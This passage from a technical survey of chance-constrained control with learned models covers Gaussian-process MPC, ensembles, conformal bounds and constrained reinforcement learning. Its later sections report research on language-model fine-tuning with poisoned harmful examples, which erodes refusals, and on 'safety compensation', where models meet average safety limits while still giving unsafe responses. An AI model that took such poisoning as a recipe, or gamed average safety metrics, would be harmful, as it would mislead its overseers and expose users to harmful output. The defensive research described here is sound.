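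A guarantee can also start from an intermediate point. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (Teutsch and Leibold, 2026) bases its guarantee on the most recent measured state from which a permitted plan existed. For the cart at 0.95, that is still the state at the start of the run.

### Robust or stochastic control

Köhler and colleagues compared robust-stochastic MPC with indirect feedback on a simulated system whose actions affect the position only after a delay. The disturbances were bounded, so both methods applied. In the first task, the controller had to hold a position near a limit that it was allowed to exceed 30% of the time. In the second, it had to stay as close as possible to a limit that it was allowed to exceed 10% of the time.

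| Controller | Task 1: relative cost | Task 1: violations | Task 2: average distance from limit | Task 2: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect feedback | 1.00 | 27% | 0.0171 | 9.5% |
| Multi-step | 1.09 | 5.8% | 0.0041 | 0.008% |
| Robust-stochastic | 1.20 | 0% | 0.0006 | 0.005% |

In the first task, robust-stochastic MPC performed 20% worse because it avoided violations that the designer was willing to accept. In the second, it stayed closer to the limit than indirect feedback and violated it far less often, because it replanned from the measured position while indirect feedback kept the margins that the engineer had computed in advance. The multi-step controller is a compromise that starts its plan from the measured state every M steps. With M = 1 it is essentially robust-stochastic MPC, and with unlimited M it becomes indirect feedback.

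Robust methods are better when the disturbances have a real bound, a violation would be intolerable, and the actions can counteract the worst disturbances. They also don't require the designer to know the disturbance distribution. Stochastic methods are better when the worst disturbance is much larger than the typical one and occasional violations are acceptable.

The risk remains when the bound is chosen for convenience. Suppose the robust controller assumes that no bump exceeds 0.3 and holds the cart's planned position at 0.7, but the bumps are really Gaussian. The chance that at least one carries the cart past the wall within 100 steps is about 13%.

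## What happens when the dynamics model is learned

The guarantees for replanning assume that the controller's equations describe the real system. A dynamics model fitted to data is only an estimate, so a prediction can fail either because the system is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model is wrong (epistemic uncertainty). More data can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. The two also build up differently over time, and a planner that treats one as the other can violate its constraints many times more often than its tolerance allows.

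### An error that repeats

One cart gets independent bumps with a standard deviation of 0.1, as before. A second cart gets no bumps, but its floor slopes slightly, which adds the same unknown drift to every step. The engineer's best guess for the drift is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

One step ahead, the two carts are equally hard to predict. Over 20 steps without corrections, the first cart's bumps partly cancel, so its position has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The second cart's drift accumulates at every step, so its position has a standard deviation of 20 × 0.1 = 2.0.

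A planner that samples a new model error at each step treats the second cart like the first. At a tolerance of 5%, it leaves a margin of 0.74 at step 20, but the second cart's actual probability of being past the wall is 36%.

The drift also changes what a 5% risk means. If bumps cause the risk, about one run in twenty ends in a crash. If the only unknown is a drift that is the same on every run, the cart crashes either every time or never, and the 5% is the engineer's estimate of the chance that it crashes every time.

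Corrections help with both problems, though less with the drift. If the cart corrects half of its error at each step, the standard deviation settles at 0.12 for the bumps and 0.20 for the drift. A cart with both bumps and drift can also estimate its drift as it moves. After 24 steps, the uncertainty about the drift falls from 0.1 to 0.02. Over the next 20 uncorrected steps, the remaining uncertainty contributes a standard deviation of 0.4, slightly less than the bumps do.

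### Gaussian process MPC

Engineers often know part of the dynamics already. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, review controllers that keep the known equations and fit a Gaussian process to whatever those equations miss. For the cart, the model becomes

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + g(x(k), u(k)) + w(k)

where g is unknown. Each logged step gives one noisy measurement of g: the new position minus the old position and the push.

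A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The engineer chooses a kernel, which sets how strongly the values of g at two inputs z and z′ depend on each other. A common choice is

k(z, z′) = λ exp( −‖z − z′‖² / (2ℓ²) )

Here λ is the variance of g before any data arrive, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which g changes noticeably. For a new input z, the fitted model predicts

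mean: k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance: λ − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

where y lists the measurements, K contains the kernel values between the logged inputs, k(z) contains those between z and the logged inputs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The controller adds the mean to its prediction and uses the variance to set its margin.

The measurements y don't appear in the variance. With a fixed kernel, the model's confidence depends only on where the data lie, so it doesn't fall when the measurements are surprising. Away from the data, it depends mostly on the engineer's choice of length scale. Suppose λ and σ² are both 0.01 and the engineer has logged 99 steps, all at position 0. The table shows the standard deviation that the model assigns to g:

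| Distance from the data | Length scale 0.2 | Length scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.031 |

At a distance of 0.6, the second model is three times as confident as the first, and the data don't favor either. With more varied data, engineers usually choose the λ, ℓ and σ² that make the measurements most probable. Scampicchio and colleagues warn that this optimization is non-convex and can stop at a poor solution.

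The controller then has to predict several steps ahead. It could use a separate model for each number of steps, but these models have many inputs and need more data. Most controllers apply a one-step model repeatedly. The predicted position is uncertain, and it becomes the input to the next prediction, so the result is generally no longer Gaussian. Scampicchio and colleagues describe four approximations:

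- Linearization replaces the fitted mean with a straight line around the predicted state. It is fast but can overestimate or underestimate the uncertainty.
- Moment matching computes the exact mean and variance of the next prediction, which is possible for some kernels, and treats the result as Gaussian.
- Sigma points are a few chosen states that the controller passes through the model to estimate the new mean and variance.
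- Sampling uses many random states, which is more accurate but slower.

In their example, the true distribution has two peaks. The three Gaussian approximations get its mean right but miss the peaks.

For the cart, linearization gives a simple rule for V(k), the variance of the position at step k:

V(k+1) = (1 + s)² V(k) + v + σ²

where s is the slope of the fitted mean and v is the model's variance at the predicted position. The rule adds v at each step as if the model's error were new each time. For the cart with the constant drift, s and σ² are 0 and v is 0.01, so after 20 steps the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.45 instead of 2.0. Moment matching has the same problem if it treats the steps as independent. Scampicchio and colleagues note that this assumption can badly distort the predicted uncertainty. A planner can avoid it by sampling a whole function g from the Gaussian process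 and using that function for the entire simulated run.

### When the confidence bounds are theorems

The model's intervals are exactly right for a single input if g is a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process and the noise is independent and Gaussian with the assumed variance. The first condition doesn't hold for the slope of a floor, which isn't drawn from a Gaussian process.

Another kind of theorem treats g as fixed. It assumes that g has a limited norm, a number that is large for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel suggests. Then, with probability at least p over the noise in the data,

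|g(z) − mean(z)| ≤ c × standard deviation(z) for every z

This bound covers all inputs at once, so a planner can treat the model error as a bounded disturbance and apply robust MPC. The planner prepares for the worst function within the bounds, so the error can repeat from step to step without invalidating the plan. If those bounds limit the drift to 0.2 per step, a plan of 20 uncorrected steps needs a margin of 4. The probability that the bound fails, 1 − p, affects the confidence in the guarantee rather than the tolerance for constraint violations.

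The multiplier c depends on the norm of g, which a finite data set can't determine, because g could have a narrow spike between two logged inputs. Scampicchio and colleagues report that engineers usually pick c by judgement. The resulting margins are useful, but the theorem no longer applies to them. The two kinds of theorem also cover different functions, because with kernels like the one above, a function drawn from the Gaussian process has an infinite norm with probability one.

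The time needed for an exact fit grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. Controllers therefore often use a subset of the data or a compressed model, and a bound proved for the exact model doesn't automatically hold for the approximation.

### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural networks handle large data sets and complicated dynamics more easily, but an ordinary network gives only a single prediction. An ensemble is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Each network often predicts a mean and a variance. The predicted variance represents noise, while disagreement between the networks reflects a lack of knowledge about the dynamics.

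The planner can again underestimate how far a repeated error accumulates. Suppose five networks estimate the cart's drift per step as −0.14, −0.07, 0, 0.07 and 0.14. If each simulated run uses one network throughout, the predicted positions after 20 steps range from −2.8 to 2.8. If the planner instead picks a network at random at each step, the standard deviation of the predicted position after 20 steps is only 0.44.

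Even with the right simulation method, no theorem relates the networks' disagreement to the true error. The networks share their data and usually their architecture, so they can all make the same mistake. If the data doesn't cover the floor beyond 0.5, all five may extend the same line and give nearly the same wrong answer. Even if the networks were independent draws from the right distribution of models, there would be a 77% chance that all five missed a possibility with a 5% probability.

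Schoellig and colleagues list ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty in reinforcement learning with a dynamics model. The safety guarantees they describe for such systems come from additions such as safety filters. For single networks, they mention error bounds based on limits on how quickly the network's output can change. Such a limit isn't enough to bound the error, because the real system may change faster between data points.

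### Learning the margin instead of the dynamics

An engineer can also leave the model as it is and measure how often the controller breaks its limits. In 2025, Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche, in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, used a Gaussian process for this purpose. Its input is the safety margin, and its output is the long-run share of time steps on which the system stays within its limits. The method works as follows:

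1. Run the controller with one margin until the system settles down.
2. Record for each of the following steps whether the system stays within its limits.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to these yes-or-no results from all margins so far.
4. Switch to the smallest margin that the fitted model predicts will meet the target. At regular intervals, or if no margin qualifies, try a random one.
5. Repeat, and at the end choose the smallest qualifying margin among those tried.

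The prediction model does not have to be correct, because the data come from the real closed loop. They include the steps on which the controller finds no plan within its limits and has to relax them.

Capone and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the final margin meets the chance constraint up to an arbitrarily small error with arbitrarily high probability. The proof assumes that the system settles into a single stationary distribution for each margin, that at least one margin satisfies the constraint more often than required, and that the satisfaction rate depends on the margin in a way that suits the kernel. It gives no formula for how much data is enough. The result concerns the long-run share of violations, and the method may try margins that cause many violations while it learns.

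They tested the method on a simulated DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another. The target was to stay within a limit on 90% of steps. Each round used 500 steps for settling and 5,000 for recording, and the margin converged after about 100 rounds, or 550,000 steps. With the final margin, the circuit stayed within the limit on 89.1% of steps in a 10,000-step test. The average control cost was lower than for three methods that compute their margins in advance, although one of them did about as well when the noise was Gaussian. Running 550,000 steps may take little time on a fast circuit, but few engineers could collect that many from a vehicle while trying unsafe margins.

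The assumption of a stationary distribution fails if the disturbances keep changing. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) proposes a margin with two parts. Every 50 steps, the method uses a Gaussian process to search for disturbance sequences that would strongly destabilize the system. The controller simulates the ten worst and makes the first part of the margin large enough to cover the resulting errors. It adjusts the second part after every step based on how often the system breaks its limits. Violations are too rare to give a steady signal, so the method also counts near misses and corrects for their estimated frequency.

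Li tested the scheme on the same converter, with model errors of up to 5% and disturbances that ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 times their normal size. With a target of 99%, the scheme stayed within the limit about 99% of the time at every disturbance level. Capone and colleagues' method fell to 85% at one level. This is expected, since their method assumes stationary conditions, and the whole 110,000-step simulation would cover only 20 of its original rounds.

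The proofs support the method less well than the simulations do. The proof that the violation rate converges to the target assumes a stationary distribution, but the distribution in the tests is deliberately non-stationary. The proof that the first part of the margin covers new disturbances assumes that any error outside the margin is larger overall than all the simulated ones, but an error can exceed the margin in one direction and still be smaller overall. The printed update formula also lowers the margin after a violation, which contradicts the description in the text and is presumably a misprint.

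Both methods learn from violations, so they can't prevent the first one. They suit limits that a system can break and recover from, but not limits where a single violation could cause irreversible failure.

### The optimizer finds errors in its favour

Optimizing over a model's predictions can give poor results even when the model is accurate on average. Suppose a controller compares 100 equally good plans, and the model's estimate of each plan's objective value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. The plan that looks best will, on average, look about 0.25 better than it is. Safety margins have the same problem. If each of 20 plans has a margin that is large enough with 95% probability, and the errors are independent, all 20 margins are large enough only 36% of the time. The optimizer tends to choose plans whose margins are too small, because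 they tend to have better predicted objective values. A bound that holds for all inputs at once is therefore much more useful than one that holds for each input separately.

A learned dynamics model often makes its largest errors far from its training data. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) illustrates this with a simulated one-legged robot hopping to a target. When the controller could stray too far from the data, it exploited errors in its model and the robot fell over. When it had to stay very close to the data, the robot stood still. With a limit in between, the robot reached the target.

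Avoiding unfamiliar actions one step at a time isn't enough, because a familiar action can lead to a state from which every continuation is unfamiliar. Kang describes a function G that looks further ahead. It starts as −log P(s, a), where P is the density of the training data at state s and action a, and then repeats the update

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(f(s, a), a′) }

where f(s, a) is the next state. If an action has a density of 0.5 but leads only to states with a density of 0.01, its value rises from −log 0.5 to −log 0.01. After enough updates, a limit on G keeps the system in regions with enough data for the whole run.

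This guarantee requires the true density and dynamics, but in practice the function is learned from data and can be wrong in unfamiliar regions. Kang reports a weaker guarantee that depends on the size of the learning error, and better performance than with one-step density limits on several simulated tasks. Staying near old data also keeps the controller from finding better behaviour elsewhere. More recent work lets the controller leave the old policy's typical states and widens its margins there.

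### A new policy changes the data

Conformal error bounds work for any learned predictor, including a neural network, as long as future cases resemble the calibration set. A new controller can break this condition by changing which situations arise.

Suppose an engineer calibrates the error bound for a pedestrian-motion predictor on data from a driver who drove slowly 90% of the time. The error exceeds the bound in 1% of slow cases and 41% of fast ones, so the overall rate is 5%. If a new controller always drives fast, the rate becomes 41%, although neither the predictor nor the pedestrians have changed. The problem is also circular, because the controller needs the error bound to choose its speed, but the right bound depends on the speed.

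*Chance-constrained neural MPC under uncontrollable agents via sequential convex programming* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by dividing the possible situations and planned actions into small regions, each with its own threshold based on the calibration cases that fall within it. The new policy may still favour different parts of a region than the old one did, so the method adds an allowance for this difference.

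The allowance rests on the assumption that the error distribution changes gradually with the input. If two inputs in a region are a distance r apart, the probability of any given error event differs by at most L × r. In a region of diameter Δ, the old and new error distributions can therefore differ by at most LΔ. To guarantee a miss rate of at most γ, the method sets the threshold so that only a share γ − LΔ of the region's calibration errors exceed it. With L = 0.1, Δ = 0.2 and γ = 5%, this share is 3%. Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting bound holds in each region, for each prediction step separately.

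The controller then alternates between planning with fixed thresholds and looking up the thresholds for the resulting plan. If those thresholds rule out the plan, the controller goes back to the previous one.

In the main test, a simulated car approached a crosswalk with one, five or nine pedestrians, who reacted to the car. The researchers used 200,000 calibration cases and a tolerance of 15%. They compared their method with adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its thresholds after observing errors:

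| Pedestrians | Success, region-wise | Success, adaptive | Speed, region-wise | Speed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 12.5 m/s | 9.6 m/s |
| 5 | 99.5% | 92.5% | 8.4 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 9 | 100% | 93.5% | 7.4 m/s | 6.4 m/s |

With a second vehicle model that included wind resistance, both methods succeeded on every run, and the region-wise method was again faster. In the first test, planning took 105 to 117 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the controller's 100-millisecond time step.

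A separate experiment tested the allowance for the shift. Without it, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision, and with a large enough L the rate fell to 0.3%. Larger regions also caused more collisions because they mixed the few high-speed cases with many easier low-speed ones, which made the high-speed thresholds too small.

The guarantee depends on L, which data alone can't establish. Checking L would require knowing the full distribution of errors at neighbouring inputs, but a calibration set rarely contains even two errors at the same input. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution can change abruptly where a pedestrian switches from waiting to crossing. The method also assumes that pedestrians in the same situation behave as they did during data collection.

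Small tolerances require much more calibration data because Δ must be below γ/L. With L = 0.1, a tolerance of 5% allows regions up to 0.5 across, but a tolerance of 0.1% requires them to be smaller than 0.01. With three input dimensions, the smaller tolerance requires 125,000 times as many regions, each with its own calibration data.

### Rare events

Learned models can misjudge rare events even without distribution shift. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) tested common uncertainty models on drone recordings of cars on German highways. To make the task as easy as possible, they ensured that every test case had close matches in the training data and gave the models each car's final lane. They then counted how often cars left the predicted range.

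The Gaussian model was reasonably accurate at tolerances of 1% and above. Below that, it often misjudged the probability of rare events by several orders of magnitude. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. Cheng and colleagues note that most neural networks that estimate uncertainty, including deep ensembles, also predict Gaussians or mixtures of them. A larger margin isn't an easy fix, because at five standard deviations the predicted range for a car extended into the neighbouring lanes and left other cars little room to drive beside it.

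A method that takes its bounds directly from the data need not assume the shape of a probability distribution, but it needs enough data to contain the rare events. In Cheng (2021), *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, the smallest tolerance that such bounds could predict accurately varied almost linearly with the amount of data. Cheng and colleagues argue that driving requires a tolerance of about one in 100 million for each ten-second period. At that rate, 32 years of continuous driving data would contain one failure on average.

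They found no planning method in the literature that anyone had tested at a tolerance below 0.1%, and even 0.1% would allow a failure about every three hours. The 2025 and 2026 experiments described above don't go below 1%.

### Which guarantees remain

The table sorts the guarantees by how a learned model affects them. "Exact" means that a guarantee holds without any assumption about the model's accuracy.

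| Guarantee | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boole's inequality | Exact | It holds for any events, but the separate risks must be correct. |
| Scenario or conformal bound from fresh, independent runs of the finished controller | Exact | The runs include the effects of model errors. The bound applies while the controller and its conditions stay the same. |
| Gaussian process bound for all inputs | Depends on untestable assumptions | The engineer must know a limit on the norm of the unknown function and on the noise. |
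| Robust MPC with a learned error bound | Depends on untestable assumptions | It is only as reliable as the error bound. |
| Region-wise conformal bound under a new policy | Depends on untestable assumptions | Errors must change gradually between situations, and people must react as before. |
| Long-run violation rate with a learned margin | Depends on untestable assumptions | The system must settle down, and nobody knows how much data is enough. |
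| Gaussian margin from a fitted model | Lost | The fitted mean, variance and shape can all be wrong. |
| Closed-loop theorem for indirect feedback | Lost | The model error can depend on the plan, so the engineer can't compute its distribution in advance. |
| Conformal bound from an old policy's data, without correction | Lost | The new policy changes which situations arise. |

The table omits ensemble spread because it never provided a guarantee. Recursive feasibility depends on whether the model changes during the run. If the model is fixed and the error bound is valid, the robust MPC proof still holds. If the controller updates its model, new data can increase the margins and rule out the old plan that the proof relies on. Li avoids this by assuming that the updated margins always fit within the old ones, and lets the controller relax its limits when they don't.

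## Training a policy under a chance constraint

A neural network policy has no planner to enforce a limit at run time, so training has to build the limit into the network's weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to slightly lower an average loss. A chance constraint is hard to train on this way because each sampled run either fails or doesn't, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that result the same.

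### Limits on the average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning usually avoids the problem by keeping the expected total cost within a budget μ. The expected total is the sum of the expected costs at each step of a run. Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the task becomes a linear program if the dynamics are known and there are finitely many states.

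But the budget controls severe failures only loosely. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, prove this with a cost that takes only two values. Let a severe failure be a cost above τ, and choose any probability α with ατ < μ. The cost is

Z = τ + η with probability α, and Z = 0 otherwise

where η is positive but small enough that α(τ + η) ≤ μ. The average cost is α(τ + η), which is within the budget, yet a share α of runs fail severely. With a budget of $1 and a severe failure defined as more than $10 of damage, 9% of runs could do $11 of damage each.

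If costs can't be negative, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a severe failure to μ/τ, here 10%, and the example shows that no better bound is possible. A designer who wants a tolerance of 1% could therefore cut the budget to 10 cents. But the smaller budget also rules out policies that often cause small costs but rarely large ones. Lu and Yi measured the resulting loss in earnings on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the tolerance for excessive overloads was 15%. Under the reduced budget, the best policy earned 0.2% less than the best chance-constrained policy. The budget method also needed far more data. It found no policy it could certify from 10,000 samples per state and action, while the chance-constrained method almost always found one from 1,500.

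Markov's inequality does not apply when costs can be negative, so a limit on the average cost no longer bounds the probability of a high cost. In Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human feedback, a learned cost model scores how harmful each response is. If half the responses score +1 (unsafe) and half score −1 (safe), the average is zero even though half the responses are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and reports models that met the average limit but still gave many unsafe responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit.

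The expected cost equals the crash probability if every run with a crash costs 1 and every other run costs 0. To assign this cost step by step, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* adds a bit to the state that records whether the run has already had a crash, so that only the first crash adds to the cost.

### A gradient for the failure rate

Training on this cost requires knowing how the failure probability changes with the weights. If the cart's policy aims at 0.84, the crash risk is about 5%, and aiming 0.01 lower would reduce it by about one percentage point. A training algorithm can't estimate this slope by holding each sampled run's bump fixed and changing the push by a tiny amount, because a run that ended at 0.7 or at 1.05 stays on the same side of the wall. The violation indicator, which is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, doesn't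 change, so its derivative is zero in each run, and so is the average over a thousand runs.

A policy that samples its actions at random avoids this problem. The algorithm multiplies each run's failure indicator by the gradient of the log-probability of the actions in that run. Stepping against this gradient makes the actions of failed runs less likely. Lu and Yi use this gradient estimate, which is right on average, but only failed runs contribute to it. At a failure probability of 0.1%, more than a third of batches of 1,000 runs contain no failures.

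Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that the estimate's variance, relative to the square of its true value, grows like 1/(pN) for N runs with failure probability p. For a CVaR constraint it grows like 1/(εN). They use Cantelli's margin instead, which depends only on the mean and variance of the total cost. Every run with a nonzero cost helps to estimate these two numbers, so the estimate stays usable at small tolerances as long as most runs have some cost. They trained policies on three simulated tasks with a tolerance of 2%, 30 times each. The table gives the share of training runs whose violation rate, averaged over the second half of training, was within the tolerance:

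| Task | Cantelli | Indicator | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on a limited battery | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reaching a target among hazards | 87% | 0% | 87% |
| Crossing an icy grid | 87% | 7% | 53% |

The Cantelli policies earned 33% to 70% as much reward as the indicator policies. On the walking task, they exceeded the cost limit in 0.2% of runs, a tenth of the allowed rate.

If the algorithm can differentiate through the dynamics, it can replace the indicator with an upper bound such as Nemirovski and Shapiro's hinge:

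φ(z) = max(0, 1 + βz)

where z is the distance past the limit. With β = 10, every run of the cart that ends beyond 0.9 has a nonzero slope, so near misses count too. Keeping the average of φ at or below 5% lets the cart aim only at 0.77, where it crashes on 1.2% of steps. A larger β ignores more of the near misses but charges more for large overshoots.

### Training through a model of the system

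Differentiable predictive control trains a policy offline on simulated runs:

1. Sample starting states, targets and disturbances.
2. Simulate several steps, with the policy choosing each action and a dynamics model computing each next state.
3. Add up the control cost and a penalty for every broken limit.
4. Differentiate this total through all the steps with respect to the policy's weights, and adjust the weights.

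Older neural approximations of MPC learn to imitate an online optimizer's solutions, so they require solving many planning problems before training. Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, note that the differentiable method needs none of these solutions. Drgoňa, Mukherjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Stochastic Parametric Differentiable Predictive Control Policies*, trained a policy for a simulated quadcopter in 28 minutes. The trained policy computed each action in 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 9.2 milliseconds for an MPC solver that ignored the disturbances.

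Drgoňa and colleagues assume a known linear model and bounded disturbances, although their examples use Gaussian noise. Their penalty is the squared overshoot times a weight. With a weight of 100, an overshoot of 0.01 gives a penalty of 0.01 and an overshoot of 0.5 gives a penalty of 25. Unlike the hinge, this penalty is below the indicator for small overshoots, so the average penalty can be low even when small violations are frequent. As with soft constraints in MPC, the weight doesn't correspond to a particular tolerance. *SD-DPC* (2026) notes that in practice only such penalties enforce the constraints during training. Drgoňa and colleagues get their probabilistic guarantee by counting violations in sampled runs of the trained policy.

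Wu and Drgoňa prove a deterministic guarantee for known dynamics with no noise. Their training loss penalizes the policy when the distance to a limit shrinks by more than a fixed fraction in one step. If the fraction is one half, a cart at 0.6 may move to 0.8 and then 0.9, but never reaches the wall at 1. The proof assumes that a suitable action always exists and that the dynamics, the limits and the policy change gradually from state to state. It doesn't extend to Gaussian bumps, which have no upper bound.

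### A planning controller as a training guide

A simulated crash is harmless, but a policy that learns on a real system has to avoid crashes while it is still learning. Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, put an MPC controller between the policy and the system during training. At each step, the policy proposes a Gaussian distribution over actions. The controller, which they call a safety guide, finds the closest distribution that meets two conditions:

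- At each step of the plan, the probability of leaving the safe set is below ε.
- The plan ends in a terminal set, again with a failure probability below ε.

The system then carries out an action drawn from the guide's distribution. Training maximizes the reward minus a penalty on the distance between the policy's proposed distribution and the guide's corrected one. Without the penalty, training would do little to discourage the policy from proposing unsafe actions, since the guide would correct them every time.

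Pfrommer and colleagues assume that the dynamics are linear, exactly known and free of noise, and that the safe set has flat boundaries. The only randomness comes from the policy's exploration, so the guide can use the exact Gaussian margin for each boundary, with ε divided equally among the boundaries using Boole's inequality.

They show that the expected number of unsafe states in T training steps is at most εT. With their tolerance of ε = 1%, the bound is 10,000 unsafe states in a million steps. In their simulation they also shrank the safe set slightly, and no violations occurred in a million steps.

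They also prove that a policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective needs no corrections in the states it visits, so the designer can remove the guide after training. This requires a network that can approximate any policy and training that finds the exact optimum, and ordinary training guarantees neither. The designer can measure the distance between the two distributions to see where the policy still depends on the guide. In the simulation, a linearized quadrotor flew full 250-step episodes without the guide. The reported results cover only the best five of ten training runs, so they don't show how often training produces a safe policy. According to Wu and Drgoňa's 2026 review, methods with deterministic guarantees still generally rely on an optimizer or a safety filter at run time.

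### Fine-tuning a language model

Language models have no safe set with flat boundaries, so Entesari and Fazlyab apply a chance constraint to a collection of stored examples instead. They start from the fact that fine-tuning a model on a new task, even with harmless data, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. Their safety examples are prompts paired with safe answers. For example i, they define the degradation

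Δᵢ = log P₀(safe answer | prompt) − log P(safe answer | prompt)

where P₀ is the probability under the reference model, before fine-tuning, and P is the probability under the current one. A positive Δᵢ means that the safe answer has become less likely. The constraint is

share of examples with Δᵢ > τ ≤ ε

In the main tests τ is 0.1, which corresponds to a 10% drop in the answer's probability, and ε is 5%. The hinge turns the constraint into

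g = average of max(0, 1 + β(Δᵢ − τ)) − ε ≤ 0

With their β of 10, the term inside the average simplifies to max(0, 10Δᵢ), so the constraint they tested caps the average degradation at 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This is again an expected-cost limit, and by Markov's inequality it keeps the share of examples with degradation above 0.1 to at most 5%. It is stricter than a limit on the plain average because improvements on some examples can't offset losses on others.

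An ordinary training step moves the weights in the direction −∇L, where L is the fine-tuning loss. Entesari and Fazlyab choose the closest direction d that satisfies

∇g · d ≤ −κg

If −∇L already does, the step stays as it is. Otherwise the method uses

d = −∇L − λ∇g, with λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖²

which meets the condition with equality. They set κ to the inverse of the learning rate, so that a single step can use up the remaining slack but no more. If g is −0.02, a step that would raise it by 0.01 goes ahead unchanged, while a step that would raise it by 0.05 is too large, and the correction limits the rise to 0.02. If g is already positive, the step has to bring it back to zero.

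This reasoning holds strictly only for very small steps and exact gradients. In the tests, g and its gradient were estimated from ten safety examples at a time, so noise could still push the model past the limit. Computing the extra gradient also doubled the time per training step.

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe answers to produce the reference model. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, up to half of which were poisoned (harmful prompts paired with harmful answers). The rest came from one of three tasks: judging sentiment (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). To measure harm, they had each model answer 700 new harmful prompts and counted the responses that a classifier rated more than 40% likely to be harmful.

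They compared their method with several other defenses. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task gradient and a safety gradient. AsFT penalizes weight changes that depart from the direction of the earlier safety training. SafeLoRA projects the finished weight changes onto directions associated with safety. The table shows Qwen-3.5-4B with half the data poisoned, averaged over three runs for each fine-tuning method:

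| Method | SST-2: harmful | SST-2: accuracy | GSM8K: harmful | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| SafeGrad | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| SafeLoRA | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |

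On SST-2, the constraint kept the harmful-response rate at the reference level and lowered accuracy by less than two points. The rate rose only from 31% to 34% as the poisoned share of the data rose from 5% to 50%, compared with a rise from 43% to 55% under plain fine-tuning. On AG News with half the data poisoned, the rate was also 34%, and accuracy was higher than with plain fine-tuning.

On GSM8K, the constraint lowered accuracy from 63% with plain fine-tuning to 27%. AsFT and SafeLoRA had slightly lower harmful-response rates than the constrained model, but their models solved fewer problems than the reference model. SafeGrad's model solved twice as many problems as the constrained model, but about half its responses to harmful prompts were harmful. On Qwen-3.5-9B, SafeLoRA had a lower harmful-response rate than the constrained model on all three tasks. The largest gap was on GSM8K, where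 SafeLoRA's rate was 50% and the constrained model's was 55%, but SafeLoRA again had lower accuracy.

### A limit relative to the reference model

The constraint limits how much the model changes, so it also preserves the reference model's rate of harmful responses, even when that rate is high. Before fine-tuning, 35% of Qwen-3.5-4B's responses to the harmful prompts counted as harmful, as did 55% of Qwen-3.5-9B's and 79% of Llama's. The initial training on safe answers had raised the rate for the two larger models, from 43% to 55% for Qwen-3.5-9B and from 55% to 79% for Llama.

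A safer reference model didn't solve the problem. Antibody, a defense that changes both the initial safety training and the fine-tuning, produced a Qwen-3.5-4B reference with a harmful-response rate of 20%. Fine-tuning this reference on SST-2 raised the rate to 27% with Antibody's own method and to 38% with Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint. The constraint had given a lower rate when they started from the standard reference. On GSM8K their constraint did better than Antibody, with 35% against 52%. They suggest that the safety examples don't capture all of the safer reference's extra safety, and that the threshold chosen for the standard reference may have been too loose for this one.

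The constraint could hold on every stored example and still miss such changes, because it tracks the probability of only one answer to each prompt. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so nearly all the remaining probability can move from other safe answers to harmful ones. The calculation also scores each word of the stored answer given the safe words before it. But when the model writes its own response, one different word near the start can lead to a long text unlike any stored answer.

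The constraint also does not bound the degradation on new prompts, since it covers only the training examples. As future work, Entesari and Fazlyab propose applying the constraint to the model's own responses, scored by a reward model.

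## Certifying a neural policy by testing it

Testing a finished policy can show how often it will fail on new runs, which a limit imposed during training can't. Once the weights are fixed, each independent run under given conditions fails with some probability p. The number of weights doesn't affect how many runs are needed to bound p, although it would under the 2008 scenario theorem, which covers decisions chosen from the data.

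### The zero-failure rule

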